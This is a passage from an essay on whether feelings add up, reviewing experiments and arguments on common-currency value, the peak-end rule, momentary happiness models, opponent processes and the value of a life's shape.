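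Cabanac also tested money, a motive unrelated to the body, by paying people to endure cold or the pain of keeping their thigh muscles tensed. Their discomfort rose steadily, and they held out longer when the pay was higher. The relation was logarithmic, so each doubling of the pay added about the same amount of time. Cabanac did not measure the pleasure of the money. He assumed that people stopped when their discomfort exceeded that pleasure, so the experiment shows a trade-off between money and discomfort but cannot test whether pleasure explains it.

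Cabanac measured both the pleasure of playing a video game and the discomfort of a cold room. Twelve people played the game for an hour in one session and rated their pleasure every five minutes. In another session, they rated how the air felt as the room cooled from 25°C to 7°C. The only instruction about the scale was to use positive numbers for pleasure and negative numbers for displeasure. In a third session, they played while the room cooled and could leave whenever they liked. Cabanac predicted that each person would leave when their two earlier ratings added up to zero. The predicted and actual times correlated at 0.98, and people stayed about five minutes longer than predicted.

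This is good evidence that people can compare feelings from different sources. The ratings came from separate sessions, but a 4 for the game seems to have balanced a −4 for the cold. It is not evidence that people add feelings, because the sum of one pleasure and one displeasure falls below zero exactly when the displeasure becomes stronger than the pleasure. A player who added the two would therefore leave at the same moment as a player who followed the stronger feeling.

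A third feeling would distinguish between the two rules. If the game is worth +3, some music is worth +2 and the cold is worth −4, a player who adds them will stay, because the total is +1, but a player who follows the strongest single feeling will leave. Cabanac noted that conflicts between more than two motivations had yet to be explored, and expected them to be very difficult to handle.

Animals make similar trade-offs. Cabanac and Johnson gave rats ordinary food in a warm shelter and placed tastier food 16 metres away, at −15°C in moving air. The rats ran out repeatedly for the tastiest food and ate up to half of their daily intake there, though some got frostbite on their ears and tails. They went only once or twice for less tasty food. Balaskó and Cabanac later found that young iguanas would leave a warm refuge to eat lettuce in the cold, but did so less as the air got colder. Rats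 and iguanas can't rate their pleasure, so these experiments measure motivational value.

Researchers can sometimes measure such trade-offs. In *Preferences for nutrients and sensory food qualities identify biological sources of economic values in monkeys* (2021), one monkey gave up 26% of the liquid on offer to get 45% more sugar, and 8% to get 33% more fat. A weighted sum uses exchange rates like these. But if its weights are fixed, the rates must stay the same when the monkey is cold or frightened, and measurements from one situation don't show that they do.

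Experiments on electrical stimulation of the brain come closest to testing addition. Rats treat this stimulation much like food or a heated nest, according to *On the neural computation of utility*. In 1994, Kent Conover and Peter Shizgal let rats choose between stimulation alone and stimulation combined with a sugar solution, and found that the sugar increased the value of the stimulation. An animal that responded only to the stronger reward would not show this effect. The rewards clearly combined, but their combined value could still have been less than the sum of their separate values.

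### Does the brain hold a total?

If the brain compares different kinds of pleasure on one scale, that scale might be detectable in brain activity. Dang, Antono and colleagues looked for it in brain scans of twenty people (*Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, 2024). On each trial, participants chose between two tones, two flickering coloured patterns or one of each, and then saw whether they had won money. Some options paid more often than others, and the odds changed between blocks of trials. The researchers used each person's recent wins to estimate how valuable each option seemed to them, then looked for brain activity that varied with that estimate.

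In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the midline behind the forehead, the areas that tracked the value of sounds and of sights overlapped. In the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, the two areas were about two centimetres apart. Dang and colleagues also trained a computer program to read the value of sounds from brain activity and then tested it on sights, and vice versa. The program did better than chance in the ventromedial region but not in the orbitofrontal one. The evidence for separate signals is weaker than for the shared one, because when the researchers tested the two orbitofrontal areas on different data, each responded somewhat more to its own sense, but neither difference was statistically significant by itself.

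A brain region can represent the values of different things on one scale without adding them. Suppose a region responds with 2 to a tone worth 2 and with 3 to a light worth 3. The region might respond to both together with 5 if it adds the values, 2.5 if it averages them, or 3 if it follows the higher one. In each case, a program that learned the scale from tones could read the value of lights. Participants in this experiment could take only one option at a time, so the scans cannot show which rule the region would follow.

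The rewards were also always money, so the experiment varied the sense through which people learned about a reward but not the need it met. The ventromedial region was active even when participants just followed instructions about what to choose, which suggests that it tracks choices as well as values. The signal Dang and colleagues measured was also about a reward that had not yet arrived. *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023) distinguishes the value people experience when they receive a reward from the value they anticipate and the value that guides their decision. The brain might therefore add up decision values without adding up pleasures.

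Disabling a brain region can show whether choices depend on it, but the results so far are mixed. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found no effect from switching off one part of the orbitofrontal cortex. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that earlier experiments on this area conflict, and that several other regions also carry value signals and influence choice.

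### The case against a common currency

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally uses a common currency. They accept that people can put different kinds of options on one scale when they need to. But someone can prefer an orange to an apple without doing so, and their choice between an orange and a car depends mostly on whether they are thirsty or need to go somewhere.

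Hayden and Niv also offer other explanations for the brain signals. In an early experiment on monkeys, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. They think these cells may encode a preference among the available options rather than a fixed worth for each reward. Some cells may only identify which reward it is. If an experiment uses only three rewards, some of these cells will happen to fire most for the best and least for the worst.

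Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the brain encodes amounts of value, its response to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should resemble its response to one offer of 0.10 ml. To their knowledge, nobody had tried this. A positive result would be important, but it would show only that amounts of juice add up. Showing that value adds across domains would require finding that juice and warmth together produce the same response as some larger amount of juice.

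Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making and intersystem competition*, defends the common currency against four objections, all of which Hayden and Niv raise in some form. One objection concerns reinforcement-learning methods, such as policy gradients, that adjust an agent's tendency to take each action without estimating what the action is worth. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the agent's tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it always takes the third action. These tendencies don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

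People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. In one experiment that Hayden and Niv discuss, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. Later they tended to pick the less punishing option, which had been the better one in its pair, over the less rewarding option, which had been the worse one in its pair. They did this even though a chance of reward is worth more than a chance of punishment.

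Sripada replies that agents of this kind use value to learn, even if they do not use it to choose. After each attempt, the method strengthens or weakens a tendency according to the total reward that followed, which can include both food and safety. He calls this a learning-phase currency, as opposed to a decision-phase currency, which an agent uses when choosing. He is right about how the algorithms work, but their designers gave them a single reward, so they cannot show that animals have one. The simulated agents with a separate learner for each need did the reverse, adding values only when they chose.

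Another objection is that the brain contains several systems that guide action, and their outputs may not be comparable. One system might predict the consequences of two actions and rate A at 12 and B at 4, while another selects B without rating either. Sripada suggests that the brain can then choose between the systems based on how accurate each has been, how fast it is and how much effort it takes. This would use a meta-level currency for comparing systems, as distinct from an options-level currency for comparing the options themselves. He cites experiments in which people planned more carefully when the rewards were larger, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. This fits a calculation of whether planning is worth the effort better than a fixed habit of trying harder for more money.

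A meta-level currency is plausible, but it gives little support to the claim that feelings from different sources add up. An agent could use such a currency to decide whether to trust its habits or its plans without weighing hunger against pain.

Hayden and Niv also point to heuristics, or shortcuts for making decisions. Under the priority heuristic, for example, a person compares options on the most important attribute and goes on to the next only if the difference is too small. Honeybee nest sites differ in about twenty ways, but each scout checks only three or four of these attributes. Sripada concedes that people who use a heuristic don't choose directly by the options' total value. But he argues that they use value to select the heuristic, because they learn which shortcuts give good results for the time they take. This may save his own theory, but he still concedes an important point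 about adding, because the feelings people ignore when they use a shortcut are never included in a total.

The last objection is that preferences depend on irrelevant alternatives. Suppose half of a company's managers would hire Ann, who is personable but not very hard-working, and half would hire Bea, who is hard-working but not very personable. If a third candidate resembles Ann, Bea will keep about half of the votes, and the other two will split the rest. Walasek and Brown (2023) think, in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, that such shifts are hard to explain if people value everything on a single scale, since that would fix the rate at which they trade one attribute for another.

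Sripada answers that this is a problem only for a formal common currency, which economists construct from preferences that are already consistent. In a mechanistic common currency, the brain generates preferences by gathering information about the options, and attention affects what it gathers. While a manager thinks about hard work, his support for Bea grows. While he thinks about personality, his support grows for both Ann and her double, and chance decides which of them comes out ahead. This explains the voting pattern well but gives up fixed weights. The manager may be adding every time, using weights that shift with his attention.

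Walasek and Brown propose, more radically, that people can compare options only with respect to a "covering value", a standard that fits a particular context. They imagine a university choosing between two lecturers. One scores 62 for research and 4 out of 10 for teaching, and the other scores 40 and 7. If no higher standard covers both research and teaching, nobody can say whether 22 points of research outweigh 3 points of teaching. Attributes that serve the same covering value can still offset each other. For example, a very outgoing teacher might make up for being slightly disorganised.

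Walasek and Brown accept that a person who gives up the common scale and relies on rankings will sometimes be inconsistent. They base this on the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining several rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Suppose the walker can stay in a barn, a hut or an inn, and ranks them as follows.

| Need | Best | Middle | Worst |
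|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Barn | Hut | Inn |
| Hunger | Hut | Inn | Barn |
| Tiredness | Inn | Barn | Hut |

If she prefers whichever option is better for more of her needs, she prefers the barn to the hut, the hut to the inn, and the inn to the barn, so she could keep switching without ever settling on one. Walasek and Brown count this in favour of their view, because people's choices do contain inconsistencies. But this supports their view more as a description of how people choose than as a guide to how they should choose.

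Even if Sripada is right on every point, he has not shown that pleasures add up. The currency he defends is "decisional", meaning its function is to select options. He thinks it probably has rich connections with pleasure and pain, but he calls these connections complex and does not explore them. His currency is thus close to motivational value. Other theorists have different currencies in mind, and Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, notes how varied the proposals are, including pleasure and pain as well as biological fitness.

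### Averages and mixed feelings

People do not always add up their feelings, even when they could. Sometimes they seem to average them, in which case a mildly pleasant conversation would lower their rating of an evening that included a delicious supper. Cabanac's experiments can't distinguish averaging from adding, because he always combined two feelings, and the average of two numbers is half their sum.

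In the 1960s, the psychologist Norman Anderson asked people how much they would like someone described by a list of adjectives. Two very favourable adjectives made a slightly better impression than the same two followed by two mildly favourable ones, as averaging predicts. But four very favourable adjectives made a better impression than two, which a simple average can't explain.

Anderson proposed that people also include a neutral first impression in the average. Suppose this impression counts as 0, a very favourable adjective as 8 and a mildly favourable one as 4, all with equal weight. Two very favourable adjectives then give (0 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 5.3. Adding two mildly favourable ones gives 24 / 5 = 4.8, and four very favourable ones give 32 / 5 = 6.4. These results match the order Anderson observed.

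Christopher Hsee found something similar with prices in 1998. People who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware offered about $33 for it. Others saw only a larger set, with the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and nine broken ones, and offered about $23. Hsee called this the "less is better" effect, but people who saw both sets side by side offered slightly more for the larger one.

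Neither Anderson nor Hsee measured how anyone felt, and both studied judgements of a single person or product, so their results are only indirect evidence about combining hunger with pain. The results do count against the assumption that people add automatically. Hsee's result also suggests that people would not defend averaging if they noticed they were doing it. Averaging is therefore more of a problem for the predictive claim about sums than for the evaluative one.

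Even if feelings add up, people may not feel the total. In 2001, Jeff Larsen, Peter McGraw and John Cacioppo questioned people before or after they saw *Life Is Beautiful*, a film that is part comedy and partly about a concentration camp. Of those who had just seen it, 44% said they felt both happy and sad, compared with 10% of those about to see it. Some psychologists suspect that such people switch quickly between the two feelings. In *Levels of Valence*, Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013) think that evidence from better measurement methods favours the view that people can feel both at once. Anthony Vaccaro and colleagues have since scanned people watching a bittersweet animation and found that brain activity during mixed feelings differed from activity during purely positive or negative ones.

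A theorist can still calculate a total for mixed feelings. A film that brings 5 units of happiness and 5 of sadness totals 0, as does a film that leaves the viewer unmoved. But the two films feel very different, so the total describes the experience poorly. This is a difficulty for the theorem of Kahneman and colleagues, which requires a single level of valence at each moment. It is less of a difficulty for inter-domain summation, which starts from separate feelings.

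Shuman and colleagues try to accommodate both mixed feelings and a single scale by placing valence at two levels. In their example, Alex reads Facebook at work, which is fun and helps Alex keep up with friends, but gets in the way of work and seems morally wrong. Each of these evaluations is a "micro-valence". To choose between Facebook and work, Alex also needs an overall feeling about each, called "macro-valence".

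Shuman and colleagues leave open whether macro-valence is a sum. Alex might weight the micro-valences and add them, count them all equally, or rule out anything too immoral and then pick the most pleasant of what remains. They expect the method to depend on how accurate Alex wants to be and how much effort that takes. They also discuss the idea that the importance of one evaluation can depend on another. For example, being able to cope with problems matters less when everything is going to plan. If a little more control is worth 3 to Alex during a crisis and nothing on a quiet day, no fixed weight on control will be right for both.

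Bad events may interact in a similar way. In 1991, Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer asked people whether they would rather have two events happen on the same day or on different days. The events concerned money, study or social life, and the two could come from the same area or different ones. People generally preferred to have two large losses on different days, but a loss and a gain on the same day. To explain this, Linville and Fischer proposed that people have limited resources for coping with bad news, and that these recover over time.

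Suppose that a loss feels like −4 by itself, but a second loss on the same day feels like −6 because the person has nothing left to cope with it. Two losses then total −10 on the same day but −8 on separate days. An additive hedonist can accept this, since the total is still the sum of what the person feels, but she can't calculate it from how each event feels by itself. If different areas of life draw on the same coping resources, a failed exam will make a lost wallet feel worse. If each area has its own resources, feelings will interact only within an area.

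Some pairs of feelings seem not to interact. *Sweet taste does not modulate pain perception in adult humans* (2020) found that sweet drinks had no clear effect on how adults felt heat pain, although some earlier studies of people and rodents had found that sugar relieves pain. The result is consistent with additive hedonism, but the drinks were plain sugary liquids and may not have been pleasant enough to affect pain.

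### A test with three domains

None of these experiments tests separability directly on the feelings people report. To do so, a researcher could combine three sources of feeling, such as air temperature, the taste of a drink and mild pain. The third source matters because preferences over only two can be separable and still have no additive scale. Three levels of each source would give 27 combinations. Participants would rate each feeling in a combination and then say which of two combinations felt better overall.

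The researcher would look for pairs of combinations that differ in temperature and taste but involve equal pain, and check whether the preference stays the same when the pain in both changes equally. Suppose one combination rates +3 for temperature and −1 for taste, and another rates +1 and 0. A participant who adds will prefer the first both when there is no pain (totals of 2 and 1) and when the pain rates −5 (totals of −3 and −4). A participant who judges by the worst feeling will prefer the second when there is no pain, because its worst rating is 0 and the first's is −1. When the pain rates −5, she will have no preference, because pain is the worst part of both. The researcher would then repeat the check with taste held equal, and again with temperature held equal.

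Separability concerns only which combination is better, so the test would work even if a step from 1 to 2 on the rating scale differed in size from a step from 7 to 8. But the researcher must match combinations by the feelings in them, not by the physical stimuli, since pain might make a drink taste worse. A harder problem is that someone in pain may give everything a lower rating because she feels bad in general. The researcher could check for this by asking some participants to rate only the separate feelings and others to judge only the combination.

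Participants should also choose which combinations to experience again, because their choices may not match their reports of feeling. If the reports pass the test but the choices fail it, an additive scale could represent how good the combinations feel but would not predict what people choose.

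## Do feelings at different times add up?

Adding feelings over time looks easier than adding hunger to pain, because a second minute of cold hurts in much the same way as the first. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman and colleagues derived an integral that does this. But people often judge a past episode in a way that no sum could reproduce, and what they felt earlier can change what they feel next.

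### Choosing the longer pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) paid 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, they held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15°C, which still hurt. The order of the trials varied, and nobody told the students how they differed. The students rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 on a dial. Their average ratings after 60 seconds were almost the same in both trials (8.4 and 8.3), and the average fell by 2.65 by the end of the long trial.

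The students then chose which trial to repeat, though they never had to repeat either one. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, which contained all the pain of the short one and more. Among the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly between the two trials. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

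The usual explanation is the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end. In an earlier study, Carol Varey and Kahneman showed people a stranger's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. People thought the series 2, 5, 8 was worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The longer series has the larger sum (19 against 15), but the average of its worst and last ratings is lower (6 against 8).

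On average, the students judged correctly that the long trial had lasted longer, but their choices correlated only weakly with judged duration (0.16) and much more strongly with remembered discomfort (0.80). Kahneman and Fredrickson's team call choosing the long trial a mistake. They doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have turned it down to keep a hand in the warming water.

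Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried a similar change on 682 hospital patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube. For about half the patients, selected at random, the doctor let the tip of the tube rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is unpleasant but less painful than the rest of the procedure. The patients did not know which version they were getting. They rated their pain every minute and judged the whole procedure afterwards.

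| | Usual ending | Longer ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Average length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Had another colonoscopy later | 48% | 53% |

Patients remembered the procedure with the longer ending as less unpleasant. The difference in return rates over about five years could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for whether patients had a previous colonoscopy, why they came and what the doctor found.

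The trial is good evidence that endings affect memory, but not that patients prefer more pain. Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 99 for the usual ending and 97 for the longer ending, so both groups had roughly the same total pain. Average pain also predicted patients' memories better (a correlation of 0.56) than the worst moment (0.44) or the last three minutes (0.33) did. The length of the procedure barely predicted them (0.10).

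### When duration counts

Psychologists call this disregard for length "duration neglect." Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, point out that the cold-water choices do not prove it. They rule out a plain sum, but a student could have counted every second and also given credit for improvement. Suppose someone adds up the pain in a series and then adds the last change. The series 2, 5, 8 scores 15 + 3 = 18, and 2, 5, 8, 4 scores 19 − 4 = 15. This person prefers the longer series because its pain score is lower, without neglecting duration.

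Ariely and Loewenstein also suspected that people leave duration out of their ratings because of how researchers question them. When a friend asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, you don't give a two-week trip twice the rating of a one-week trip. The friend wants to know what the place is like and can decide separately how long to stay.

To test this, the researchers played people annoying sounds that lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. When people rated each sound by itself, duration had a much smaller effect than the loudest moment (standardised weights of 0.12 and 0.44). When people said how much they would want to be paid to hear the sound again, the weight on duration rose to 0.33, not far below the 0.42 for the loudest moment. Duration also counted for more when people compared each sound with a standard one or chose between the two. But people preferred sounds that got quieter at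 the end under all four methods. The way researchers ask the question may explain much of duration neglect, but it does not explain the preference for a better ending.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results on how people evaluate past experiences. The peak and end correlated at 0.58 with later evaluations, and duration had almost no effect. But the average over the whole experience predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. Since an experience with a good peak and end usually has a good average too, these correlations alone cannot show that people ignore the rest.

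In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) asked 1,889 people, mostly in Germany, to report how happy they felt several times a day for four weeks, and then to judge their happiness in hindsight. The average of the daily reports explained 46% of the variation in how happy people said they were in general. Adding each person's happiest and last reports raised this only to 48%. When people estimated their average answer over the four weeks, adding those two reports made no detectable difference.

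Memories of ordinary weeks thus seem more accurate than memories of holding a hand in cold water, but they may still not reflect total happiness. Everyone in the study looked back on the same length of time, so ranking people by average happiness would give the same order as ranking them by total happiness. We therefore cannot tell from this result whether a fifth good week would have made anyone rate the whole period higher.

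### A total that memory gets wrong

An additive hedonist can accept all these findings. If the students' pain had a total while their hands were in the water, remembering it poorly afterwards doesn't change that total. *Objective Happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) similarly argued that an episode should be measured by the integral of momentary feeling, whatever people later remember. This is a sound reply on behalf of the evaluative claim, though the experiment gives no reason to prefer a plain sum to a discounted one.

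In remarks that appear in Marginal Revolution's *Do you know what made you happy?* (2003), Kahneman said that people decide by their memories, and that remembered utility is the only thing they can learn to maximise from personal experience. If so, someone who wants the greatest total pleasure can't learn how to get it from memory alone. She would need a diary of how she felt at the time, or advice from someone who had kept one.

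It also becomes unclear which of a patient's preferences a doctor should follow. Kahneman and Fredrickson's team consider a doctor who adds a mildly painful interval to a procedure only to improve the patient's memory of it. Few patients would agree to this if the doctor described it in advance, but most who had experienced both versions would probably choose the longer one again. Doctors normally trust a choice more when the patient has experienced both options, but here that experience would lead patients to choose more pain.

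Sometimes the longer version could have the better total, because remembering and dreading are feelings too. If the extra interval adds 3 units of pain but spares a patient 5 units of dread before the next appointment, her total improves by 2 units. This could justify the doctor's plan, but it doesn't explain the cold-water choices. None of the students mentioned any benefit of the long trial that would have made the extra pain worthwhile.

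### Happiness from one moment to the next

Earlier events affect present feelings as well as memories. In 2014, the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and colleagues published a model of this effect. Volunteers repeatedly chose between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every few choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment. The following equation predicted the ratings:

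Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all the choices so far, from j = 1 to the present choice, t. The terms are:

- w₀, the person's baseline happiness
- CR, the certain reward, if the person took the sure amount
- EV, the expected value of the gamble, if the person gambled
- RPE, the reward prediction error, which is what the gamble paid minus its expected value
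- w₁, w₂ and w₃, which set how much each of these matters
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes older events count for less

Suppose that w₂, the weight on a gamble's expected value, is 1, that w₃, the weight on the difference between the result and that expected value, is 2, and that γ is 0.5, so each effect halves with every later choice. A gamble that pays either £4 or nothing, with equal probability, has an expected value of £2. A win is £2 better than expected, so it adds 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6 to happiness. A loss is £2 worse than expected, so it adds 2 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −2. One choice later, these effects have shrunk to 3 and −1. Most of the happiness from a win comes from doing better than expected, and it soon fades. In the experiment, the money people had accumulated did not explain how happy they were. More than 18,000 people who played a smartphone version showed a similar pattern.

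Later studies changed the terms in the sums. In 2016, Rutledge and colleagues had people play alongside a partner and added terms for inequality. On average, people were less happy when their partner got either more or less than they did. In 2020, Bastien Blain and Rutledge used a task in which people had to learn how likely each option was to pay, while the size of the prize varied independently. Happiness depended on whether people won when they had thought a win unlikely, not on the size of the prize. The last term in their sum therefore compares a win or loss with the person's estimate of the chance of winning, and leaves out the amount of money.

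The effects of separate wins and losses can be added up in the original equation, because the volunteers could see what each gamble might pay, so their expectations did not depend on earlier results. The win that adds 6 at first goes on to add 3, 1.5 and so on, for a total of 12, and every other win or loss has its own fixed total. The totals are no longer fixed when people learn what to expect from experience. Someone who has won £4 every time comes to expect £4. Her next win has an expected value of 4 and a prediction error of 0, so it adds 4 at first instead of 6. Ten wins in a row therefore add less than ten times as much as the first.

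### Expecting to feel good now or later

In *Time matters* (2025), Daniel Jäger and Jascha Rüsseler studied how feelings at different times influence a choice before people make it. Thirty-five students saw one of three symbols at a time and either passed or gambled 15 points on it. One symbol lost nine times out of ten, but it came up less often each time a student gambled on it and more often each time a student passed. Accepting the loss therefore earned more points in the long run, because a symbol that usually won then came up more often.

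Before some of the choices, students rated how they felt on seeing the symbol, how they would feel just after the result, and how they would feel on seeing their final score. All three ratings helped predict whether they gambled. A rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of gambling by 7.7 for the final-score rating, 5.0 for the feeling just after the result, and 2.7 for the current feeling. When the researchers explained how the game worked and ran it again, the students relied less on how they expected to feel just after the result and more on their current feelings.

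In a second experiment, 36 students did best by passing up likely wins, rather than by accepting likely losses as in the first. How they expected to feel just after the result no longer had a clear overall effect on their choices. When the researchers explained the game, the students relied more on how they expected to feel about the final score, which had not happened in the first experiment. Jäger and Rüsseler suggest that an actual loss draws attention to the near future more than a missed gain does, but their samples were small for detecting such differences.

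The weight on each time horizon changed with how the game was framed and what students knew about it, which is evidence against fixed weights. The results do not show whether students add up feelings over time, because how someone will feel on seeing a final score is a single feeling, however many rounds led up to it. Jäger and Rüsseler also acknowledge that students may have been rating how profitable a symbol was rather than how it made them feel.

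### Feelings that produce their opposites

Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in 1974 that a strong feeling sets off its own opposite. In their opponent-process theory, an event causes a first reaction that starts quickly and ends soon after the event does. This triggers a second reaction of the opposite sign, which builds and fades slowly. At any moment, a person feels the first reaction minus the second. With repetition, the second reaction grows stronger, begins sooner and lasts longer, so the first feeling seems weaker and the after-effect gets stronger. Novice parachutists, for instance, tend to be terrified in the air and dazed on the ground, while experienced ones are only tense beforehand and elated for hours afterwards.

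To see how this affects a total, suppose someone takes a drug once an hour and each dose causes a first reaction of +10. The opposite reaction is −2 during the first dose and becomes 3 points more negative with each further dose. When the person stops, the opposite reaction halves every hour. After one dose, the person feels −1, then −0.5, then −0.25 and so on, for a total of −2.

| Number of doses | Feeling during latest dose | Total during doses | After-effects if the person stops | Final total |
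|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 13 | −5 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 15 | −8 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 − 11 = −1 | 14 | −11 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 − 14 = −4 | 10 | −14 | −4 |

Five doses give a total of −4, whereas valuing the first dose at 8 and multiplying by five would give 40. Two doses give the highest total, 8. The third feels pleasant but lowers the final total to 7 because it makes the after-effects worse. After three doses, the next hour will feel like −4 without a fourth dose and −1 with one, so a person who looks only an hour ahead will take it, reducing the final total to 3.

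If we reverse all the signs in the table, it describes something unpleasant that becomes worth doing with practice, such as swimming in cold water. One swim then totals −6 and five swims total +4. *Does hormetism work?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers whether people should seek out small hardships for this reason. One reader objects that school was a long series of stressful challenges and brought no satisfaction. Another doubts that soldiers in freezing mud come to enjoy it, and suggests that the body can produce only a limited amount of the opposite reaction. There may be such a limit, but until someone can measure it, defenders of the theory can use it to explain away any case in which the theory fails.

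Opponent processes are consistent with the additive view, since the table itself adds feelings. But if each feeling depends on earlier ones, as the theory holds, a planner can't give a dose, a meal or a swim a fixed value and add up the list. She has to predict how the whole sequence will feel, and two plans with the same events in a different order may have different totals.

### The shape of a life

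The philosopher David Velleman argues that a complete record of someone's feelings would still leave out part of how well their life went. In "Well-Being and Time" (1991), he compares two lives that contain equal amounts of momentary well-being. One begins in misery and steadily improves, while the other begins well and steadily gets worse. Most people think the first life is better, even though their totals are equal.

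Velleman thinks later events can change what earlier ones meant, and that an upward slope isn't good in itself. Two people might each have ten unhappy years of marriage and then become equally happy, one by working through the problems with her husband and the other by divorcing and finding someone else. The first can see the bad years as having helped bring about her later happiness, but to the second they were a waste. Frugé, in *Aggregating Personal Value*, reads Velleman as denying that momentary goods ever combine into a total for a life. On this reading, how well a life goes over time is a separate kind of value that depends on the life's story.

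The intuition about rising lives may come from the same bias as the cold-water choices. Ariely and Loewenstein note that most people would rather have four dental treatments with pains of 5, 4, 3 and 2 than the same four in reverse order. That preference for improvement led the students to choose more pain, so perhaps we shouldn't trust it when judging whole lives either. This objection has some force against the two slopes, but much less against the two marriages, because both lives improve by the same amount at the same time.

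Fred Feldman, a philosopher who defends hedonism, replies that a person can take pleasure in the shape of her life, and that the hedonist adds this pleasure to the rest. This also covers the marriages, because the woman who saved hers looks back with satisfaction and the one who divorced looks back with regret, so their totals were never equal. Velleman's defender can make the totals equal by giving the divorced woman unrelated pleasures, such as better holidays. The hedonist must then say that neither life is better, which is consistent but will not persuade anyone who shares Velleman's intuition.

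A defender of adding could instead claim only that the total measures how a life felt, not how well it went. Kahneman moved in this direction. In a 2018 interview, he said that it was much more important for people to be satisfied with the story they remember and tell about their lives than to feel happy in the moment.

### Does the right total depend on the person?

Frugé thinks that Velleman and his opponents all assume that one rule for combining goods must hold for everyone. He argues that the rule for each person depends on which way of combining goods that person values. If someone cares about doing better each year, a decline makes her life worse by more than the pleasure she loses. If someone else just wants as much good as possible, the value of his life is the sum of the goods in it.

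Frugé begins with a cup of coffee that tastes good (+7) but burns the drinker's tongue (−5). Nothing in the pleasure or the pain determines that they should cancel out to leave 2, so something else must. Many philosophers believe that a thing can be good for you only if you care about it in some way. Frugé extends this to totals, arguing that a sum that ignored the improvement a person had worked for all her life would not measure *her* good.

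His view also allows for differences between species. Frugé's cat will put up with hunger while he eats, in the hope of better scraps afterwards, so it seems to care about the hunger and the scraps together. It shows no sign of preferring its treats later in life rather than earlier, so its well-being may be a simple sum of its feelings. A lobster may not care about any collection of feelings as a whole. If it doesn't, Frugé thinks it can have good and bad moments but no overall well-being.

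People change their minds about what they value, which makes it hard to say which rule applies to a whole life. Frugé answers that the rule at any time depends on the person's attitudes up to then, with past attitudes interpreted in light of present ones. He does not say how to weigh these attitudes, so nobody could calculate a total for a woman who wanted adventure at twenty and stability at sixty. Another worry is that few people have thought about how to combine goods. Frugé replies that the attitude can be as simple as wanting one's life to go well. He points out that many animals wait for better rewards, but he admits that most of the experiments involve giving up a small good for a larger one. An animal could do that by preferring the larger reward, without having any attitude toward a total.

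Feldman's argument can also be used against Frugé's view. Perhaps caring about improvement doesn't change the rule for summing goods, and a person whose life improves just has an extra good to add. Frugé objects that this extra good would have to be implausibly large. If a life's goods sum to 100,000 and valuing its steady rise makes it worth 105,000, a single attitude must supply 5,000. A hedonist can reply that the extra good builds up over time. A woman who took 0.2 units of pleasure in her progress every day for 25,000 days would gain 5,000 units.

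He also presents a paradox. Suppose a man values an even life, and his has been perfectly even so far. If its evenness now brings him 2 extra units of good, his life is no longer even, so he loses the 2 units, which makes it even again, and so on without end. This is a real difficulty for a theory on which actually having an even life makes him better off. Feldman's hedonist avoids it because the man's pleasure depends on his believing that his life is even. The man can keep enjoying that thought after the pleasure has made it slightly false.

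On Frugé's view, if a simple animal such as a lobster has no overall well-being, its death is neither good nor bad for it, however much pleasure or pain it would otherwise have felt. Frugé still holds that each moment of pain is bad for the lobster, and that there are facts about how many such moments it has. If a cook can kill a lobster in a way that hurts it for one minute or in a way that hurts it for ten, she has a strong reason to choose the first. Frugé can explain this by the smaller number of bad moments, but then the cook is adding up the lobster's pain, even if the lobster can't add it up itself.

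## Is valence a level or a rate of change?

A cook who thinks ten minutes of pain are worse for a lobster than one minute is treating pain as a level, with each minute adding to the total. In several theories, valence is instead a rate of change, so a feeling is good while things are improving, bad while they are getting worse, and neutral while they stay the same.

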